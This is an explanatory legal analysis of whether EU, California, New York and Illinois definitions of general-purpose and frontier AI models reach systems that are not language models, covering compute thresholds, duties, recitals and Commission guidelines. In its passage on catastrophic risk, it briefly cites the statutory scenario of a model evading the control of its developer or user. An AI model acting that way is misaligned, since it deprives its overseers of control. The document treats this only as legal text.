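# Would Legal Definitions of General-Purpose and Frontier AI Models Cover Systems That Are Not Language Models?

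## Which laws are at issue, and what do they ask of a covered model?

Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on companies developing the most capable AI models. Depending on the law, a company must write technical documentation, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents to a public authority. These duties apply only if the company's model fits a definition in the law. Legislators wrote those definitions when the leading models were language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

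Companies and universities also build capable systems that are not language models, such as models that design proteins or steer robots, and programs that master games by playing them. Suppose a company trains a system that can run a chemistry laboratory, from planning the experiments to operating the equipment, but never produces a sentence. It may be as useful as the best chatbot, and as dangerous in the wrong hands. Whether the company has to produce a safety report depends on how it trained the system, how much computing power it used, where it offers the system and how much money it earns.

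### How developers train different kinds of system

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers collect a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text, including a half-written computer program or an unanswered exam question. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers.

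The guessing stage uses self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting hidden or later parts of its training data, so people do not need to label examples. It is similar to covering the last word of a newspaper line, guessing it and then checking. The method does not require text. A developer can also train a network to fill in a hidden part of a protein sequence or predict the next second of a video.

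In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward signal and adjusts itself to get more reward, much as a dog learns to sit when it is given biscuits for sitting. This may require no collected data. A chess program, for example, can play millions of games against itself and learn only from the results.

A neurosymbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit rules, logic or search. For example, tax software might use a neural network to read a photographed receipt and then apply the written rules of the tax code to the amount. A brain-like system has a learning method or structure modelled on the brain, whether in ordinary software or on special hardware. Some of these systems use artificial neurons that stay inactive until their input changes, so a doorbell camera that used them would do almost no computation while the porch was empty.

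Real systems mix these methods. Many language models undergo reinforcement learning after they learn to predict text, and a neurosymbolic system may use a language model for its neural part. Here, "non-language system" means an AI system whose developers did not train its core to produce text or speech.

### Counting training compute

Lawmakers needed a way to single out the largest models, and they mostly chose training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a short formula that works for many language models:

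C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its forecast and about four more when the program works out the correction. The guidelines apply the formula to "Model A", an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

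6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 75 followed by 21 zeros. A developer would need about 130 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's heavier duties normally begin, and about 1,300 times as much to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in the California and New York statutes.

The formula works for large language models that use the common transformer design, but not for every other system. The guidelines offer a second method for systems the formula does not fit, which is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieved. An image-generating model in the same annex took 200,000 hours of chip time. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. This method does not require a token count, so a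 robotics company can use it as easily as a chatbot company can.

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for how general or capable a model is. But it is a practical measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines accept an error margin of 30 per cent.

### A description, a size threshold, then duties

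Each of the four laws describes the kind of model it covers, sets a size threshold, and lists duties.

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Meeting this definition is enough to trigger a first set of duties. Because the definition is open to interpretation, the Commission added a non-binding first test, which it calls an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and imposes extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

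The American laws start from a different term. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA archive of AI laws, covers foundation models, which it defines as AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A company that trains a frontier model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

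New York copied this scheme. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same tests, and *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, traces the act's definition of a frontier model almost word for word to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, reports that the Illinois legislature largely modelled it on the California and New York acts. Its main new duty is an annual audit, which has the same $500 million threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois duties start in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

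Using a lot of compute is therefore not enough by itself to bring a system under the EU, California or New York rules. On a plain reading, a program that can only play chess stays outside all three, however much compute its developer uses. The developer of a very general system trained with little compute could have the EU's first set of duties but none under the California and New York statutes.

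| Law | Dates and status in December 2026 | Size thresholds | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024. Duties for general-purpose AI models apply since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. | 10^23 FLOP in the indicative criterion; 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity. | European Commission |
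| California SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025. In effect since 1 January 2026. | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large developers: published safety framework, risk summaries. | AGORA; Cooley |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025; amended version signed 27 March 2026. Takes effect 1 January 2027. | Same as California | As in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. | New York State Senate; Cooley |
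| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026. Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028. | Frontier models, on the California pattern; $500 million revenue for the audit | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers. | Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |

### What a covered developer owes

The term "safety report" is imprecise, and some covered developers don't have to produce anything that fits it. Under the EU's first set of duties, as the European Commission summarises them for companies, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties mostly involve documenting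 what the model is and what went into it, and providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of them.

The safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. It must then evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models. The Commission can fine providers that breach either set of duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

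In California and New York, every developer that deploys a frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report need only give the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, the document most people would recognise as a safety plan. They must explain in the framework how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, how they secure the model's parameters and how they handle risks from using the model inside the company. They must also add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and send the state a summary about internal use, normally every three months.

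The framework is about catastrophic risk, which both statutes define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A system could do most of this without producing text. The imaginary laboratory system is an obvious candidate for the first item.

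All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which include actual catastrophic harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York allows 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

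California's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. So does New York's main penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model on investors' money and had little revenue would therefore have to produce a transparency report and incident reports in both states, but would face neither of these penalties.

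### Where the laws stand in December 2026

New York's law changed a good deal on the way to its start date. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025 and then signed the negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first version required yearly independent audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment, Cooley note, removed both. Illinois has since revived the audit. (Accounts differ by a day on when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act: Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) has 6 July and Latham & Watkins have 7 July.)

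New York's RAISE Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will administer the act, and large developers must register through an online portal by that date, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement.

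As of early December 2026, the federal government had not overridden state AI laws, and it was unclear whether it would. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for national legislation, and on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law. Congress can, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

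Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the bill covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and that its first version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, notes that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed Trahan's version, a developer would have to check its system against the federal definition and the definition of any state with stricter rules.

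## Does the EU definition require self-supervised training?

On the best reading, the EU definition does not require self-supervised training. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act mentions self-supervision only as an example of how a developer might train a general-purpose AI model, so a model trained another way can still meet the definition. This matters for non-language systems because requiring self-supervision would exclude any system trained purely by reinforcement learning, however many things it could do. Some guides to the act, including one from a German regulator, present self-supervision as a standard feature of general-purpose models, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

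### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is one long sentence, which *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces in full. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The table lists the definition's parts in order.

| Words of Article 3(63) | Role in the definition |
|---|---|
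| "an AI model" | Condition, although the act never defines the term |
| "including where such an AI model is trained" on a large amount of data with "self-supervision at scale" | Example |
| "displays significant generality" | Condition |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Condition |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Clarification: a download and a paid online service count equally |
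| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Condition: integration must be possible, but nobody needs to have done it yet |
| except models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their market release | Exception |

The act gives no figure for "significant generality" and does not say how many tasks make a wide range. Burden and colleagues suggest a way to measure both. They would test a model in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They would compare the results with human performance and combine them into a single measure of generality. They deliberately do not set a pass mark. Since the measure comes from test results, a reinforcement-learning system and a self-supervised one would get the same score if their results were the same.

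The EU definition does not require self-supervised training, because it introduces that training with the words "including where". A toll on "a vehicle, including where such a vehicle runs on electricity, that can carry more than eight people" would apply to both electric and diesel minibuses, but not to an electric two-seater. The phrase about electricity only makes it clear that electric minibuses are not exempt.

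Article 3(63) has the same structure. The clauses that begin with "that" contain its conditions, which are that the model displays generality, can perform many tasks and can be integrated into other products. Self-supervision appears outside those clauses. The legislators could easily have made it a condition by writing "an AI model that is trained using self-supervision and that displays significant generality".

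Courts tend to assume that legislators include words for a reason, but the act does not give a reason for mentioning self-supervision. One plausible reason is to prevent a provider from arguing that a model is not general-purpose because it was trained on a task that looks narrow, such as predicting the next token. A model trained this way can still translate, write software and answer medical questions.

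### How the Court of Justice would approach the sentence

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what EU legislation means. It normally considers a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to, a method it set out in *Merck* (1983) and has repeated many times since. When the wording is clear, the Court rarely lets context or objectives override it.

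The AI Act exists in 24 languages and every version is equally authentic, so a judge can't settle a dispute over its meaning from the English wording alone. The Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, and in *Bouchereau* (1977) that where they diverge, a provision should be interpreted by the purpose and general scheme of the rules. The Court also looks at drafting history, and confirmed in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) that the origins of a provision can be relevant to its meaning.

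Recitals are part of the context and often explain what the legislators were trying to do. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the provisions. Recitals 97 to 99 can therefore help a judge choose between two possible meanings of Article 3(63), but they could not add a training requirement to the article or remove one from it.

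### What recitals 97, 98 and 99 add

The legislators explained in recital 97 that the definition should rest on the "key functional characteristics" of a general-purpose model, in particular its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks competently. A functional characteristic is something a model can do, so the way the developer trained it is not one.

The same recital notes that training usually takes a lot of data and that developers use different methods, with "self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning" as examples. (In unsupervised learning, a program finds patterns in data without labels, for instance by grouping shoppers with similar habits.) The recital lists self-supervision as one of several methods and joins the last two with "or", which suggests that self-supervision is not compulsory.

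Even if the legislators were listing stages that one model goes through, the recital would only describe what is typical, which is not enough to create a condition. They might have meant stages, since by 2024 many developers trained language models with self-supervision first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but the word "or" fits that reading poorly.

Recital 98 is the most useful recital for arguing that self-supervision is required, but it describes only one way for a model to qualify as general. Under it, a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" should count as general and as competent at a wide range of tasks. This does not necessarily exclude models trained in other ways. The legislators introduced the criteria with "inter alia" (among other things), which implies that there are other ways to qualify.

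Read literally, recital 98 would also treat a billion-parameter model trained by self-supervision on protein sequences as general, even if it could only complete such sequences. But the article requires a model to be capable of a wide range of distinct tasks, and under *Nilsson* a recital cannot displace that requirement. A judge would probably treat parameter count and self-supervision as evidence of generality, which a provider could rebut with evidence of what its model can do.

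In recital 99 the legislators called large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose model because they can flexibly generate content, "such as in the form of text, audio, images or video", which suits them to many tasks. They did not mention training. A strict self-supervision rule would put the status of image generators, one of the act's own typical examples, in doubt. Developers commonly train them on pictures paired with captions, many of them written by people. Engineers could disagree about whether a human-written caption is a label and, if it is, whether the training still counts as self-supervised.

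### The rest of the act, and its purpose

Other parts of the act also fit the broad reading. The first definition in Article 3, for an "AI system", requires no particular training method. *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), a German commentary on the article, reprints the recital behind that definition, which shows that the legislators wanted enough flexibility to keep up with rapid technological change. The recital concerns systems, so it does not settle what a general-purpose *model* is. But it would be a little strange for the legislators to make one definition flexible and tie another in the same article to a single training method.

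The documentation duties also suggest that the definition does not require self-supervised training. Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, include among the things a provider must record the model's "training methodologies and techniques", the reasons for the main design choices, and information about the training data "when applicable". A duty to explain the choice of training method makes more sense if providers have a choice. This is modest evidence, since even providers of self-supervised models make many choices about training.

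The act aims to encourage trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose two companies sell models with the same abilities and the same potential for harm, one trained by self-supervision and the other by reinforcement learning in a simulator. If self-supervision were a condition, only the first company would have to document its model and, above the systemic-risk threshold, test it for dangers. That difference would serve no obvious safety purpose. The condition would also give developers a reason to choose a training method for its legal effect. Burden and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they made resistance to circumvention one of the requirements for their own approach.

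The argument from purpose has a limit, because the act is also meant to provide legal certainty, a goal mentioned in recital 97. A judge could not extend the definition to every dangerous system just because doing so would be useful. The argument is persuasive here because the wording already supports it.

### The German and French texts

Neither the German nor the French version makes self-supervised training a requirement, and the German is, if anything, clearer than the English. The German text that Ukrow prints introduces self-supervised training with "einschließlich der Fälle, in denen" ("including the cases in which"), so there must be other cases. The German drafters also put the whole phrase between dashes, which separates it from the conditions that follow. The French text has "y compris lorsque" ("including when").

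Comparing language versions is worthwhile because translations of the act contain mistakes. The published German definition of a biometric categorisation system left out the word "nicht" (not), which turned an exception for minor, ancillary features into a condition. The Council of the European Union circulated a correction in September 2025, more than a year after publication, in *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). That document corrects nine language versions, including the German and French, but does not change Article 3(63) in any of them.

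Ukrow also compares language versions to interpret a different definition. The German definition of a "serious incident" covers disruption of the "Verwaltung" of critical infrastructure, a word that can also mean public administration. The English text uses "management", so he concludes that the provision is about running the infrastructure. The comparison is simpler for Article 3(63) because the English, German and French versions agree.

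### Where "self-supervision at scale" came from

Lee and Chaudhry point out that the European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI. The proposal classified AI systems by use, such as recruitment or border control, and a model that people could use for almost anything did not fit that scheme. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to decide what to do about the models behind it.

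In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which popularised the term "foundation model". The paper's current version defines this as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. The EU definition repeats the exact phrase "using self-supervision at scale", and it also refers to a wide range of tasks and uses the word "downstream". The EU negotiators probably borrowed this wording, directly or through somebody else's draft, although no official document seems to confirm it.

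The Stanford researchers wrote that foundation models are "generally" trained using self-supervision, which described what most developers did at the time. Their definition also allowed for foundation models trained in other ways. If the EU's phrase about self-supervision came from that definition, it was originally an example of how such models are trained.

Neither the Council's definition nor the Parliament's mentioned self-supervision. According to europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and they reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. The Council wanted to regulate "general purpose AI systems", which it described by what the provider intended them to do, such as recognising images, translating or answering questions. The Parliament added a definition of a foundation model as a model trained on broad data at scale,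 designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California's legislators later chose very similar words.

The phrase therefore entered the definition late, between June 2023 and 2 February 2024, when national ambassadors endorsed the compromise text containing it. By then the negotiators had replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a paper about testing language models against the act, quotes a slightly different wording, "including when trained with a large amount of data", which appears to come from a text the legal editors had not yet revised. They seem to have changed "when trained" to "where such an AI model is trained". Both versions contain "including", so the word does not look like a mistake made in the final edit.

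Academic work on the terminology covers the period just before this episode. David Fernández-Llorca and colleagues examined policymakers' choice of terms before the final agreement. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they concentrated on four terms: AI system, general-purpose AI system, foundation model and generative AI. The list omits "general-purpose AI model", which is understandable given how late the negotiators settled on that term. The public record therefore shows roughly when the self-supervision phrase was added, but not who proposed it or why.

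### The case for the narrower reading

Three publications describe the definition as if self-supervision were part of it. The editors of the study by Burden and colleagues introduce general-purpose models as AI models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", omitting the preceding words "including where such an AI model is". Lee and Chaudhry quote the definition correctly, but their list of its elements includes that the model "is trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", which they illustrate with the roughly 300 billion words reportedly used to train an early OpenAI model. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a web page from Germany's network regulator, also starts with the full text. It then contrasts a specialised model that finds faults on a production line with general-purpose models, which it describes as learning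 from very large amounts of data without a predefined task ("self-supervised training").

None of them argues that self-supervision is a legal requirement. They were summarising, and nearly every general-purpose model they could have been describing was trained that way. The editors' omission looks like a shortened quotation, because the study prints the whole definition four pages later. One of the two editors, Fernández-Llorca, had written about the act's terminology and would have known the text well. The study also carries a disclaimer that its content does not represent the Commission's position. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's page, the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

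A lawyer for a robotics company could still argue for the narrow reading. She might first argue that the broad reading makes the phrase redundant, because a definition that covers every training method need not mention one. But an example can remove a doubt, as with the electric minibus, and without the phrase it would be unclear whether the definition covered models trained on only one task.

She could then argue from the definition's history that the legislators may have meant to regulate only self-supervised models. They were reacting to ChatGPT, took their vocabulary from a report about foundation models, and mentioned self-supervision again in recital 98. Most of them probably were picturing self-supervised models. But they defined the category by what a model can do, and they named reinforcement learning in recital 97. Legislators often write rules that reach beyond the case that prompted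 them, and the Court applies the rule they adopted.

Her best argument might be about fines. EU law requires rules that carry penalties, including these, to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. She could say that a company can hardly be blamed for treating self-supervision as part of the definition when a regulator, a professional association and the editors of a study for the Commission all describe it that way. That might help reduce a fine, but it is less likely to change the definition, because the clarity requirement protects companies from strained readings, and the ordinary meaning of "including" is the broad one. The same argument would be stronger against "significant generality", which is vague.

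If the narrower reading were right and self-supervision "at scale" were a condition, companies would also need to know how much of it was enough, and the act sets no threshold. For example, a developer might train a robot mostly by reinforcement learning after a short self-supervised stage on video, and could not tell from the act whether that stage was large enough. This imprecision need not cause trouble if self-supervision is only an example, but companies must be able to tell whether they meet a condition for legal duties.

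Taken together, these points make it unlikely that the narrower reading would survive in court.

### No ruling so far

As of early December 2026, no court judgment or Commission decision on this clause appears to have been published. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several parts of the act. It rewrote the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions of company sizes there, but left point 63, which contains the clause, unchanged. Not much follows from that, because the amendments were mainly meant to simplify other duties.

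The question could reach the EU courts in two ways. A company disputing a fine from the Commission could go to the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A national court hearing a relevant dispute could also refer the question directly to the Court of Justice. Until one of these happens, companies will mostly rely on the Commission's guidelines, whose indicative criterion does not depend on whether a model learned by self-supervision.

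## How does the European Commission apply the definition to models that do not produce language?

The Commission starts by assuming that a model is not general-purpose if it can produce neither language nor images or video from a written description. It makes an exception for a model that proves to be general. But it has not published an example of such a model, so a company with a broad robotics or laboratory system has to judge for itself whether the exception applies.

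### The indicative criterion, step by step

The European Commission begins its July 2025 guidelines by conceding that Article 3(63) lists general factors but no specific criteria a company could check its model against. It also thinks it is impossible to list every task a general-purpose model should be able to do, because these models have so many uses. It therefore based its test on how much compute went into training and what the model produces, both of which a developer already knows.

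In paragraph 17, the Commission combines them into the indicative criterion introduced earlier, which requires that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language may be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. Because a model must meet both conditions, a robot controller that outputs only movements fails the criterion however much compute its developer used.

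Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. Conversely, a model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general and competent enough. In a separate FAQ, the European Commission mentions this second exception only for models below the compute threshold, but paragraph 20 applies it to any model that fails the criterion, including one that fails because of its output.

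The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says each case will need its own assessment. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls them a de facto standard for compliance. Enforcement has begun, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

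The European Commission does not seem to have published a revised version of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) by early December 2026. On 1 May 2026, the official publication page still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update from the summer of 2026, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the matching day and month suggest that the year is a mistake.

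### What changed between the draft and the final text

The AI Office first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, ten times lower than the later figure of 10^23. The proposal appeared in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a working paper from April of that year. Both thresholds are meant to represent the model described in recital 98, which has a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, but they assume different amounts of data. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion.

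The European Commission explains in a footnote why it raised the threshold. Universities or research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower figure purely for research, and the Commission decided that these were not representative of the models the act should cover. It based the final figure on eight widely used models, seven that generate language and one that generates images, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The threshold of 10^23 FLOP was therefore not based on models that predict weather or move robot arms. The increase makes little practical difference to such models, because they fail the criterion on output at either threshold.

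Two other changes matter more to non-language systems. The AI Office originally intended to presume that a text or image model above the threshold was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. The law firm Orrick found in *EU Commission* (2025) that the final text no longer mentions legal presumptions. A company usually has to disprove a presumption, but it is less clear who has to prove what under the indicative criterion in the final text.

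Under the draft, models that could generate neither text nor images might also have qualified if their generality and capabilities were comparable to those of models that could. A robotics company could have compared its model with a small language model that qualified. The final text omits this comparison, so the company would have to rely on the wording of the act.

### Why the Commission favours language

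The European Commission explains its choice of outputs in paragraph 19. A model trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities. Models that generate images or video can usually do less, but the Commission includes those that work from text because their output is varied enough to be used for many different tasks.

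This is a reasonable description of the models on sale in 2025. A language model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test, and its developer does not have to build a separate output for each job. No weather model could do anything similar. But the Commission's claim is about what language models can *typically* do compared with others, and it does not imply that a model without language must be narrow. The Commission itself accepts that image generators can be general, although they do not produce sentences.

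Every way of meeting the criterion still involves language. An image generator qualifies if a person can tell it in words what to draw. Paragraph 19 does not discuss a model that takes its instructions from demonstrations and responds with movements, which would use no language as input or output.

The European Commission took a more open position in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers it wrote before it finished the guidelines. It wrote that a model can be sufficiently general within a single modality, "such as text, audio, images, or video", if that modality is flexible enough. Movement is not on the list, but "such as" means the list is not exhaustive. Movement can probably be flexible enough, since a pair of mechanical hands could cook, sew or repair a bicycle, but a model that can only open and close a valve would not qualify.

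According to the same document, a model can still be general-purpose if its developer has tuned it to be especially good at one task or in one field. So a company could not take a broad laboratory system outside the rules just by advertising it as a chemistry product.

### What the examples settle

The European Commission illustrates the criterion with ten examples. In nine of them, listed in the table, the model is trained using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

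| What the developer trained the model to do | Does the output meet the criterion? | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from a broad range of text | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Transcribe speech | Yes, it produces text | Not general-purpose if it can only transcribe |
| Read text aloud | Yes, it produces speech | Not general-purpose if it can only do this |
| Generate music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes, sung words count as speech | Not general-purpose if it can only make music |
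| Generate sound effects | Yes, it can produce poor-quality speech | Not general-purpose if it can only make sound effects |
| Increase the resolution of images | The Commission says yes | Not general-purpose if it can only do this |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | The Commission says yes | Not general-purpose if it can only do this |
| Play chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose if it can only play them |
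| Model weather or physical systems | No | Not general-purpose if it can only do this |

The tenth example is a language model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot perform many tasks. It is not general-purpose because its training compute is below the threshold and its capabilities are narrow.

The two image examples do not quite fit the criterion. Paragraph 17 mentions only images generated from text, but a program that sharpens a blurred photograph starts from an image. The sharpening example dates from the draft, whose test covered any generated image, and the Commission may not have updated it. The mismatch does not affect a photo sharpener, which is too narrow to qualify anyway. Whether the criterion covers images generated from other inputs would matter more to a company whose model generated a wide variety of images from sensor readings.

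Of the Commission's examples, developers of non-language systems are most likely to cite the chess model. Its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP, but it cannot generate text, speech, or images or video from text, so the criterion indicates that it is not general-purpose. The Commission then considers what the model can do, and if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, this "confirms" the result.

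The result could differ for the system described earlier that can run a whole chemistry laboratory, even with the same compute of 10^24 FLOP and no language output. The first two steps would come out the same way. At the third, the system's range of abilities would contradict the criterion's result instead of confirming it, and paragraph 20 would make the system general-purpose if the range is wide enough. The chess model is excluded because it both fails the criterion and is narrow, so the example cannot show what happens to a broad model that fails the criterion.

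The other examples include a broad model that meets the criterion, narrow models that meet it and narrow models that fail it, but no broad model that fails it. The European Commission's draft did include one, a model trained only on speech, which the draft criterion did not cover. The Commission concluded that this model should count as general-purpose because benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) showed that it could do about as much as a general-purpose text model. When the Commission later added speech to the criterion, the example no longer illustrated a broad model that fails it, and the Commission did not add another.

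### What "exceptionally" means for developers and the regulator

The word "exceptionally" in paragraph 20 could be a prediction that general models without language will be rare, or it could set a higher standard, requiring a non-language model to be remarkably general. The prediction is the better reading, because Article 3(63) sets the same test for every model and a non-binding document cannot make that test stricter for some of them. The legislators left "exceptionally" out of the definition, though they used it in the procedure by which a provider can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk.

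Even as a prediction, the word affects how companies behave. Imagine a manufacturer of household robots whose model, trained with 10^24 FLOP, can learn to cook, clean or mend clothes from a few demonstrations. The company's lawyer can see within minutes that the model fails the criterion. The company does not have to report this to anyone, and it has little reason to measure how many tasks the robot can perform, because good results would be the best evidence that it had to give the EU documentation.

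The criterion may also discourage the company from adding a useful feature, the ability to describe the robot's plans in words before it acts. With this feature the robot could generate language and would meet the criterion, but without it the robot would not, even though its other abilities would be the same. Paragraph 20 should in theory lead to the same answer for both versions, but the company would find it easier to argue that the silent version falls outside the definition.

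Relying on the criterion is risky, however, because the upward exception applies without a Commission decision. If the household robot's model is general enough, it is a general-purpose AI model from the start, and the company is in breach if it sells the model in the EU without the required documents. The Commission can only fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently, so honest reliance on the criterion should help. It would help less if the company had told investors that its robot could do any job in the house. Since the first set of duties is mostly paperwork, a cautious company might comply anyway.

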